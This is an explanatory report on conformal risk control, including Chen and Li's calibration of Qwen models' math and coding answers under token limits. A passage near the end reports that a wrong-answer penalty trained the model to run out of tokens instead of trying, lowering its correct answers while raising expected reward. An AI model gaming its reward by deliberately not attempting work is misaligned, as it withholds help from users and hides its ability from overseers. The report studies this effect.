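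In all three applications, the researchers compared a score that predicts the loss with one that divides the predicted loss by the predicted benefit. For drugs, the benefit was again activity or diversity. For the other two applications, they rewarded long patient stays and X-ray reports with many definite, correct findings. The choice of score made little difference to the total benefit, apparently because dividing by the predicted benefit left the ranking almost unchanged.

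In the simulations, which used two ways of generating data and three kinds of loss, the ratio score usually had a higher total benefit, and the loss score accepted more cases. The gap was widest with a loss that changes smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as the outcome improves, where dividing by the benefit substantially reordered the cases. Bai and Jin suspect that the simulated data also had stronger signals than the real data. A practitioner can check whether dividing by the benefit is worthwhile by comparing the two rankings near the threshold before collecting any new losses.

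In the simulations, SCoRE used almost the whole loss budget. The methods based on uniform bounds accepted far fewer cases, partly because their guarantee is stronger and holds with high confidence. Under an average-loss limit, the version of SCoRE without random numbers left some of the permitted loss unused, especially with small calibration samples, and the randomised versions came much closer to the limit. The results are averages over many runs, so they confirm the average guarantee but don't show how often a single calibration exceeded its target.

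### Calibrating a language model's answers

Chen and Li applied conformal risk control to language models that must answer within a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). They used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the models usually ran out before answering a math problem. Forcing them to stop reasoning and answer produced many more correct answers, but also many more wrong ones. On the DAPO problem set, Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 7.6% to 28.6% of problems, and its wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%.

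Tail-CRC has two separate stages. The first trains the model on 400 problems under the token limit, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The second freezes the model and calibrates the score threshold used to choose which answers to submit. The score measures how improbable the tokens in the written answer were under the model, averaged over the most improbable 10%. Calculating it requires only one answer per problem.

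With 300 calibration problems and a budget of 6.5%, the threshold lets through at most 18 wrong answers on those problems, since (1 + 18)/301 is 6.3% and a 19th would raise it to 6.6%. The table shows the trained 8B model's results as percentages of all test problems. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Test and token limit | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
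|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 30.3% | 5.8% | 29.3% | 16.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 41.8% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 18.0% |
| DAPO, 4K | 18.9% | 7.1% | 41.4% | 33.9% |
| DAPO, 8K | 26.4% | 5.9% | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, 4K | 8.3% | 7.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, 8K | 11.8% | 4.8% | 62.8% | 54.7% |

On Omni-MATH at 4K, calibration removed about 81% of the wrong answers and 43% of the correct ones. It withheld roughly one correct answer for every two wrong ones, so it was worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one. After calibration, about 26% of the submitted answers were still wrong. The 6.5% budget applies to all problems, and the model submitted answers to fewer than a quarter of them. A user who sees only submitted answers would need an average-loss limit on those answers.

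Two of the six results in the table exceed 6.5%, which is allowed because the guarantee holds only on average. When Chen and Li redrew the split between calibration and test problems 2,000 times, wrong answers on Omni-MATH at 4K averaged 6.31%, which matches the theoretical figure of 19/301. Certifying the error rate among submitted answers with high probability was much harder. The method they used, Learn then Test, produced only 3 of 72 possible certificates on Omni-MATH with this score, all for an error limit of 30%.

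Their comparison of scores on DAPO at 8K shows how a better ranking turns the same budget into more correct answers.

| Score | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise over all tokens | 6.2% | 37.7% |
| Most surprising 10% of tokens | 5.9% | 39.1% |
| Most surprising 5% of tokens | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| Most uncertain 10% of tokens | 6.2% | 43.7% |

(The last score measures how uncertain the model was before it chose each token, which requires access to its full probabilities. The researchers made these comparisons after the original tests.)

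The 4B model is an example of what happens without exchangeability. On DAPO, it made so few mistakes that the calibrated threshold let every answer through. With the same threshold on Omni-MATH, it answered 9.8% of problems incorrectly at 4K and 12.8% at 8K. Recalibrating on Omni-MATH reduced these figures to 3.7% and 5.8%, without retraining the model.

Penalising wrong answers during training, instead of setting a threshold, can teach a weak model to use up its tokens rather than solve the problem. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, not answering has a higher expected reward than an attempt that is less than 50% likely to succeed. On DAPO at 4K, the penalised 8B model ran out of tokens on 58% of problems, compared with 36% without the penalty, and its correct answers fell from 41.4% to 29.4%.

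After the researchers calibrated both versions to the same 6.5% budget, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones was 26.8 percentage points without the penalty and 19.6 with it. The unpenalised model's advantage was smaller on Omni-MATH at 4K. At 8K on that test, the penalised model kept 4 percentage points more correct answers after calibration, so training without the penalty does not always give the best set of submitted answers.
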